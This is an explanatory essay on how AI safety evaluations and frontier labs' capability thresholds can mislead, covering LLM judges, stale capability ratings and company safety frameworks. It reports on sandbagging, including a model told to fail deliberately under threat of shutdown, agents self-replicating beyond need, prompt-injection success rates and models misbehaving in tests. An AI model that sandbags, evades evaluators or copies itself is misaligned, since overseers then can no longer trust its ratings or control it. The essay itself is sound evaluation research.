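AI judges usually repeat their own verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times on the same data with randomness turned down, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. The models were much more consistent than the CVSS raters who scored the same flaws nine months apart.

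But a judge can be consistent and wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but its verdict changed in 38% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Stronger models did much better, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed about 2% of its verdicts. Averaging a judge's scores over several runs makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concludes from essay marking.

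### Do judges use the context they get?

An LLM judge that ignores context would look very consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is reliable. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges the same prompts under different safety rules. One set of rules counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral questions about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. They were also just as accurate with no rules, which suggests that they mostly apply the standards they learned in training.

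The judges understood the rules better than this suggests. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and kept the definitions the same, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. A company that wants a judge to follow its own policy might therefore get better results by leaving out the word "safety".

The two studies asked judges to do different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large drops in *Safe for Whom?*. A profile adds facts about the user without changing what counts as harm, while the new rules required judges to call safe what they had learned to treat as unsafe, or the reverse. *Safe for Whom?* also told its judge to go through each part of the profile before scoring.

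Judges can also respond to context they should ignore. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate 1,520 responses, sometimes with an extra sentence about what would happen to the rated model. The share of subtly harmful responses that one judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to the model's deployment to millions of people. The judge never mentioned the extra sentence in its written reasoning.

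That was the largest shift in the experiment, but part of it may be noise because the judge ran with some randomness. The other two judges ran without deliberate randomness and still became more lenient on the same responses, by 4 to 7 points. A company could therefore get better safety ratings without improving its model by mentioning an upcoming launch in the judge's instructions.

### How to separate context from noise

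Suppose a team scores 100 findings, learns more about the deployment, and scores them again, and 45 of the scores change. The team can't attribute all 45 changes to the new information, because some scores would have changed anyway. Many did when CVSS raters rescored the same vulnerabilities with no new context.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) recommends comparing the results of any change to a judge's set-up with those of an unchanged repeat. In its test of general answer quality, repeating the same evaluation moved the overall score by only about a point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in an average, but they still matter to a team that has to act on one particular finding.

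*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) adds two more comparisons. It tests whether office agents respect permissions, but the design would work for severity raters too. For the payments agent, it might look like this:

| Version of the case | What the rating should do |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same description | Stay the same |
| Different company name and record order | Stay the same |
| Payments now need human approval | Fall |
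| No information about approval | Be the same whether or not approval is really needed |

If 20 of 100 grades change in the first version, 22 in the second and 45 in the third, context probably explains about 23 to 25 of the last 45 changes. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish the effect of context from noise, because noise should raise grades about as often as it lowers them, while requiring approval should mostly lower them.

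With human raters, it is better to show each version to a different random group, since anyone who sees two versions can guess what the experiment is about. The groups also have to be fairly large. If individual scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, comparing two groups of three people can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 points or more on a single case, while two groups of 21 can detect a difference of about 0.6.

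To find out whether context would change the order of findings, researchers need to vary two things at once. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) does this with two pictures of a lifting sling, one of which shows damage, and two requests, one about lifting a load and one about a lesson with no load. With the damaged sling, a risk label changes from 1 to 0 when the request changes from lifting to the lesson. With the other picture, the label is 0 for both requests. The interaction is the difference between those two changes:

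(1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

The same calculation applies to two findings in two deployments. If the interaction is zero, the findings rank in the same order in both deployments. A large interaction can reverse that order, as it did for the help-desk chatbot and the payments agent.

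## Why do dangerous-capability ratings go out of date?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Many of these tests have answers that a program can check, so they rely less on opinion than harm scores from human or AI judges do. But the result still depends on the test's setup, and it describes one model on one date.

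Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how testers turn results into ratings. The lab starts with a threat, such as a criminal using a model to attack a company, and picks tasks that stand in for it. For hacking, these include 40 challenges from the Cybench benchmark, in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text. The lab runs the model as an agent on an isolated machine and compares its score with two thresholds. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. Crossing the "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing the "red line" means stopping development or deployment.

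One of the lab's tests checks whether an agent launches copies of itself without being told to. The lab recommends treating a safety score below 0.4 as an early warning that a model may be in the yellow zone. It proposed this threshold after seeing the results, so 0.4 partly reflects how the models of July 2025 scored.

### Better tools and more computation

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, gives it tools and manages its steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model scored 33% with a light effort to get good performance out of it and 62.2% with a heavy one. If a developer had set a 50% threshold, the same model would have scored above or below it depending on who built the scaffold.

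Even the format of the questions can change a model's safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a model that scored 90% on a bias test and 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Some scaffolds change the format in this way, so a safety score for the model alone may not apply once somebody builds an agent with it.

Testers also limit how much computation a model can use, usually by capping its tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gains varied a lot:

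| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
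| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two computing tests were small partly because their budgets at most doubled, while the FrontierMath budget rose tenfold. HealthBench is better evidence that more computation sometimes doesn't help, since its budget rose about 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems, so it represents about one and a half of them.

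The hacking results matter more for dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that the UK AI Security Institute tested were still improving when the budget reached 50 million tokens. A score from a smaller budget is therefore a minimum, and McFadyen and colleagues find that such scores can underestimate newer models by a larger margin, because newer models make better use of large budgets. The models could see whether each attempt had worked, which seems realistic because an attacker usually knows when a break-in has succeeded.

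More computation doesn't help every model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens barely changed its success rate on Cybench, even though it had reached that limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more computation raised success on Cybench unevenly and gave no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks. If this pattern holds more widely, tests that allow little computation will underestimate attackers' abilities more than defenders'.

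Ratings also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Shanghai AI Lab counts some tasks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five tries. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a 99% chance in 20. Attackers can often retry easily, so a rating based on one try, or even five, may understate the risk.

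### Fine-tuning, safeguards and access

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but people may keep using the original model's rating for the new version. Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned four models on ordinary instructions mixed with bad medical answers, then tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When only 1% of the training data was bad, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another.

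Those increases are measured against the original models, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the bad answers. Dishonesty is also a tendency, not a dangerous skill. Still, a customer who fine-tunes a model on slightly faulty data probably doesn't expect to make it less honest on unrelated subjects, so they would have little reason to repeat the safety tests.

Safeguards can change a result without any training at all, as Claude Fable 5's new filter did. Liu and colleagues tested a much simpler safeguard, the text file in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software keeps its core instructions. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own files. The researchers then took one agent's rewritten file, gave it to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each:

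| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | Successful attacks with the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The agents became safer, perhaps because many of the posts they read were about security. With only 30 attacks per model, the smaller changes are uncertain. On a forum full of bad advice, the agents might have weakened their instructions instead. Either way, a rating from before the 48 hours would describe instructions that the agent no longer had.

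New access can make a harmful task easier by removing steps. The simulated networks in version 1.5 give a rough idea of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59% when it had to exploit a single flaw on one machine. It scored 37% on groups of machines, some of which had no flaw to find, and 13% when it had to break into one machine to reach the next. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the gaps don't measure the effect of access alone. But if a company gives an agent a login inside its network, the agent can skip the steps Claude failed at in the hardest test, so the 13% score would probably understate the risk.

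### When other models improve

A rating of what a model adds to existing tools can also go out of date when other models improve, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. Research on what AI in general can do goes out of date for the same reason.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in published papers trail the best available models. It ranked the models in 12,668 papers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The models in the median paper were 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test, and the gap is growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

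Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was checked gave the date of the test, so most of these gaps rely on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways, so the gap for the rest could be larger. The index also measures general ability, and a model could fall behind on it while remaining just as useful for a particular kind of harm.

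The missing dates are a problem because readers told that "AI" can't do a dangerous task need to know which model the researchers tested and when. But by the study's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

### Models that recognise a test

All these changes can make a correct rating wrong later, but a rating can also be wrong from the start. If a model detects that it is being tested, it can deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers treat the low score as a sign of safety, so the model gets a safer rating than it should.

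Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and a score of 60% would trigger extra safeguards. The model recognises half the questions as part of a test and picks at random among four options on those. Its score falls to 52.5%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Giving the model more computation wouldn't raise the score, because it would still answer those questions at random.

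Crude sandbagging is easy to catch. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that told a model it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible. A model that does this well will score below the 25% it would get by guessing, which it can only do if it knows the answers. A model that can hit a believable target score is much harder to catch. When Shanghai AI Lab asked models to aim for particular scores on a general knowledge test, the models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hitting those scores.

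In both experiments, the researchers told the models to do badly. The results therefore show that models can hide knowledge, but not how often they do so without being told to.

### What a trial with 153 novices can tell us

Most capability ratings rely on tests of the model alone, but many threats depend on whether the model helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

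The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The researchers found no significant difference on any single task either.

This is good evidence that the models didn't turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the people with language models would finish, against 18.8% of the others, and a result anywhere near 40% would have been obvious.

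The result is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Only nine people finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval also includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the researchers originally assumed.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with language models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,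 so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The finding applies to a narrow set of models and users. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available for only about the last two weeks. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped the model to spot a problem. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so those filters don't explain the models' weak effect. But the trial doesn't show what experts, teams or more skilled users could have done with the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

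Whether the result carries over to later models depends on why the beginners failed. If they mainly lacked hands-on skill, a model with better answers might not help much. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials to use, while a 2026 model gave the right recommendations. That weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to current models, but it doesn't show that beginners would now succeed, since nobody has repeated the trial with the better advice.

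The trial also gives some support to *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on beginners' lack of laboratory experience. More than half the people without language models managed to grow cells, which was thought to need a lot of hands-on skill.

The result of a new trial would also depend on its baseline. Hong and colleagues compared people using language models with people using only the internet. A trial that compared a new model with existing ones could show almost no gain, even if both groups did far better than the 2025 participants. Company trials also usually test one model at a time, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out, whereas a real attacker could use several.

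### Shanghai AI Lab's two reports

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report (version 1.0) put no model in the red zone. Its February 2026 report (version 1.5) doesn't assign zones. The overview table is similar to the old one but has no ratings column, so no rating formally went up or down between the two reports.

| Risk | Rating in version 1.0 | Models in version 1.5 | Tests in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
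| Hacking | Green | New | 17 new scenarios |
| Persuasion | Mostly yellow | New | Similar tests on other AI models |
| Deception | Mostly green, some yellow | New | New fine-tuning experiment |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green | Mostly new | New tests of agents' memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some yellow | Same as before | New scenario |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out | Not retested | Not retested |
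| Collusion between agents | No rating | Not retested | Not retested |

The change log lists no new thresholds. For hacking, deception and AI research, both the models and the tests changed, so we can't tell which caused any difference in the results.

The hacking results are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but their table shows three models doing so in one of three challenges. This affects the headline score, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 0.335 but would have about 0.27 without the firewall success. The lab's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, contains the same contradiction.

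The persuasion results are the best evidence that ratings go out of date because the models themselves change. Each of the ten new models shifted a simulated voter's opinion in the intended direction at least 82% of the time. Large shifts were more common than small ones, the reverse of the pattern in version 1.0. If the lab used the same simulated voter both times, newer models are probably more persuasive.

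Self-replication is the clearest case for attributing changed results to the test rather than the models, because the lab tested the same 21 model variants both times. In version 1.0, an agent had to keep a service running as demand rose. In version 1.5, it had to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. The lab recorded how often each model expanded to more than three copies, which it calls overuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 70%. (The change log calls this "Operation Recovery", apparently by mistake.) The rate for Qwen3-32B with reasoning fell from 80% to 40%.

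The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten runs per model. A change from none to seven out of ten is very unlikely to be chance, but Qwen's fall from eight to four could be.

Version 1.5 doesn't convert these results into safety scores. If we define the score as one minus the overuse rate, much as the lab does in its fraud test, Claude's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.3 and Qwen's would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. With the warning line at 0.4, Claude would move from green to yellow and Qwen from yellow to green, although neither model had changed.

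It isn't obvious which result should count. The new instructions told the agent to keep its service available, and the correct solution was to set up a separate copy. Making more copies than the task needed is more worrying. A cautious developer could use the worse of the two results, but then a model's rating would tend to get worse as testers add scenarios, even if the model stays the same.

The biology rating has the opposite problem, because it hasn't changed. In its most recent rating, the lab still can't rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested in July 2025. Those models are from the same period as the ones in the Hong trial, where the models' bad advice may be partly why beginners failed.

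## What do AI companies' capability thresholds fix in advance?

Most leading AI developers have published frameworks built around the rule that a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want both the threshold and the safeguards to be measurable. A company would name a test score that indicates danger and a minimum figure for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops.

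AI companies usually describe the dangerous ability in advance, but decide later which tests count, what score is too high and often which safeguards are enough.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds).

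Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has a fixed baseline: what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's new release therefore can't reduce how much help a model is judged to add, although it can on Anthropic's CJS scale for jailbreaks.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its staff weigh the evidence for each model. They put Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model between CB-1 and CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

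Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

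The time estimate nearly doubled, but CB-2 isn't defined by how long the work takes. A team that could do the work alone in 15 days needs more time, not a rare specialist. The feasibility score seems more relevant, since a plan that probably won't work is a poor substitute for an expert. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a score of 6 would count as CB-2, outsiders could have checked its decision.

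Anthropic specified its tests in advance until 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This argument has some merit, because a better scaffold or a larger computing budget can change a score considerably. But Anthropic could change the tests between models and still fix the pass mark before each round, which would at least stop anyone from choosing the mark after seeing the result.

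A model's rating stays the same even when its safeguards differ between users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations must apply and pass vetting to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

### How Anthropic loosened its required safeguards

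GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, tied each capability level to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the link. Anthropic could deploy only a model that was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards.

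Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Anthropic's own plans differ little from its recommendations for the industry at CB-1, where it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The gap is larger at CB-2. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers. Its own plan is to apply CB-1-strength protections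 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers about the worst threats. So when a model reaches CB-2, readers know what Anthropic thinks would be safe, but can't assume that Anthropic will do it.

Anthropic's obligations can become stricter or looser depending on what its rivals do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it has promised to match them. But Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to report when a model's absolute risk is significant,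 even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This deals with much of the "boiling frog" problem, in which risk builds up through small increases that each seem acceptable, provided that Anthropic's estimates of absolute risk are reasonably accurate.

The policy has no procedure for moving a model back below a threshold, but Anthropic has changed the thresholds themselves. In 2024, it decided that its original threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help didn't require ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It also revised CB-2 in May 2026. Raising a threshold has the same effect on a model near it as lowering the model's rating. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which Stelling and colleagues consider essential, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

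### When does Anthropic reassess a model?

Anthropic originally retested its models every three months. After finishing one round three days late, it lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones.

Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

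These triggers work well for new models, but less well for new uses of existing ones. If Anthropic gave an existing public model access to more tools, it might not have to publish a new analysis until the next Risk Report. Yet one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could cross that threshold because its permissions changed, without becoming more capable.

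### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic's most precisely worded threshold, which is also its most disputed, is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast, research automation is a plausible reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

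"Twice as fast" means that developers make two normal years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together make a 9-fold improvement. Two normal years would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so developers would need to achieve an 81-fold improvement in one year for progress to be twice as fast.

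Whether progress crosses the threshold depends on what it is compared with. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the speed of research compared with a world without it, but the observed speed hasn't changed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

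Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. He cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. That sounds very close to the threshold, but if METR's figure compares research with and without AI tools, it isn't enough to show whether the model crossed it, because Anthropic also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

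Anthropic had already admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". It decided to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This seems a good way to handle a borderline case, because it relies less on a yes-or-no answer that nobody can give with confidence. The position may have changed since Mythos 5.2 came out. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has now activated part of its policy.

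A company can also slow down without naming a threshold. Anthropic says its policy allows it to pause at any time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company suspended the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to ratings more firmly. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The framework leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board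 committee oversees them.

OpenAI first used the Critical rating in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company tightened its safeguards and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), paused its largest planned training run of the kind. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating.

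Acting on the preliminary evidence was cautious, and it avoided two weeks of argument about a label while training continued. But some alarms will be false, so a company needs a way to withdraw a provisional rating. Otherwise, its staff may become reluctant to assign one.

The Critical label doesn't depend on where Astra runs. OpenAI explains that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, "with the right tools and access". A copy of Astra on an isolated machine has neither, but is still Critical. A fixed label is reasonable for a company deciding how well to guard the model, because a thief could supply the tools. It is much less useful to a customer who wants to know how much harm a particular product could do.

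In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for new legal requirements in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Anthropic's triggers could miss such integrations.

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak, because OpenAI could meet it by being slightly safer than a reckless competitor. eWeek reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, so these terms may change soon.

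### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

Aviation and nuclear companies often have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that AI developers typically use: that a model is unable to do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it is unlikely to try.

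A developer could argue in a safety case that the payments agent can't send more than $100 without approval. That argument fails if somebody raises the limit. The safety case has an advantage over a label like High because it states the facts it depends on, so anyone who changes one of them can see that the case needs to be reviewed.

OpenAI wants to use safety cases before it continues any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

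OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different protections for different stages, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by the public.

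This lets decisions reflect context that a single rating would obscure. A model in an isolated research environment has no public users to misuse it, so the main danger is that it gets out. Once staff use it, the developer has to worry about what it does to internal systems. At release, there are far more possible attackers, even though the model hasn't changed. But the quality of the reviews is limited by the quality of the arguments submitted, and OpenAI both writes those arguments and makes the decisions.

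### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company regularly tests its most powerful models and sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it gets to a critical level.

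An early warning is useful because a model can become more capable between tests, but the alert has to be set well below the critical score. A better scaffold can add almost 30 points to a model's score, so with a ten-point margin the alert could come too late.

A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case review before public launch. For abilities that could speed up AI research, the company also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

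| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Descriptions of abilities, minimum protections at CB-1 | Descriptions of abilities, whether safeguards apply from release or development | Descriptions of abilities, recommended security levels |
| Judged at the time | Which tests count, whether benefits justify the risk | Whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | Whether the safety case is good enough |
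| What prompts a new assessment | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model | Changed capabilities or riskier integrations | Regular testing |
| Effect of rivals | Can justify going ahead or require Anthropic to match them | Can lower requirements, with conditions | Can affect which safeguards it adopts |

Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, with 65 criteria based on practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standards are the reviewers' own, since one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal that the criteria come from. But a company that copied the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, so some of the standards are within reach.

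Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### Should companies set risk thresholds instead?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers replacing capability thresholds with limits on risk. For example, a company might promise that its model won't raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a limit is closer to what people care about, and it takes account of context, because safeguards and users affect the risk.

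A capability threshold applies equally to two deployments of the same model, even if one is ten times as risky as the other. Suppose 100 people a year try to cause a disaster with a public model, 10% of them get past its filters, and 1% of those succeed. The expected number of disasters is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If the developer instead offers the model without filters, but only to vetted laboratories, and one would-be attacker a year gets through the vetting with the same 1% chance of success, the expected number is 0.01 a year.

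But nobody knows the inputs. If each of the three numbers for the public model could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 2.7 disasters a year. A company that had set a limit of 0.05 couldn't tell whether it was meeting that limit, and if it wanted to release the model, it could easily find reasons to prefer the lower figures.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. Companies would set risk thresholds, use them to work out where the capability thresholds should be, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. Testers could check whether a model had reached a capability threshold, and the risk threshold would explain why that capability matters. The three researchers also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk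 is acceptable.

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the risk left after safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is low. In September, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. So evidence about behaviour can raise a rating even if nobody has measured a new ability. But because the ratings don't include numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

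### Limiting what a system can reach

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to address the risk of humans losing control of AI systems without first settling how capable a model is. They think researchers don't yet understand which abilities and tendencies would cause this loss of control, and they propose managing three things outside the model.

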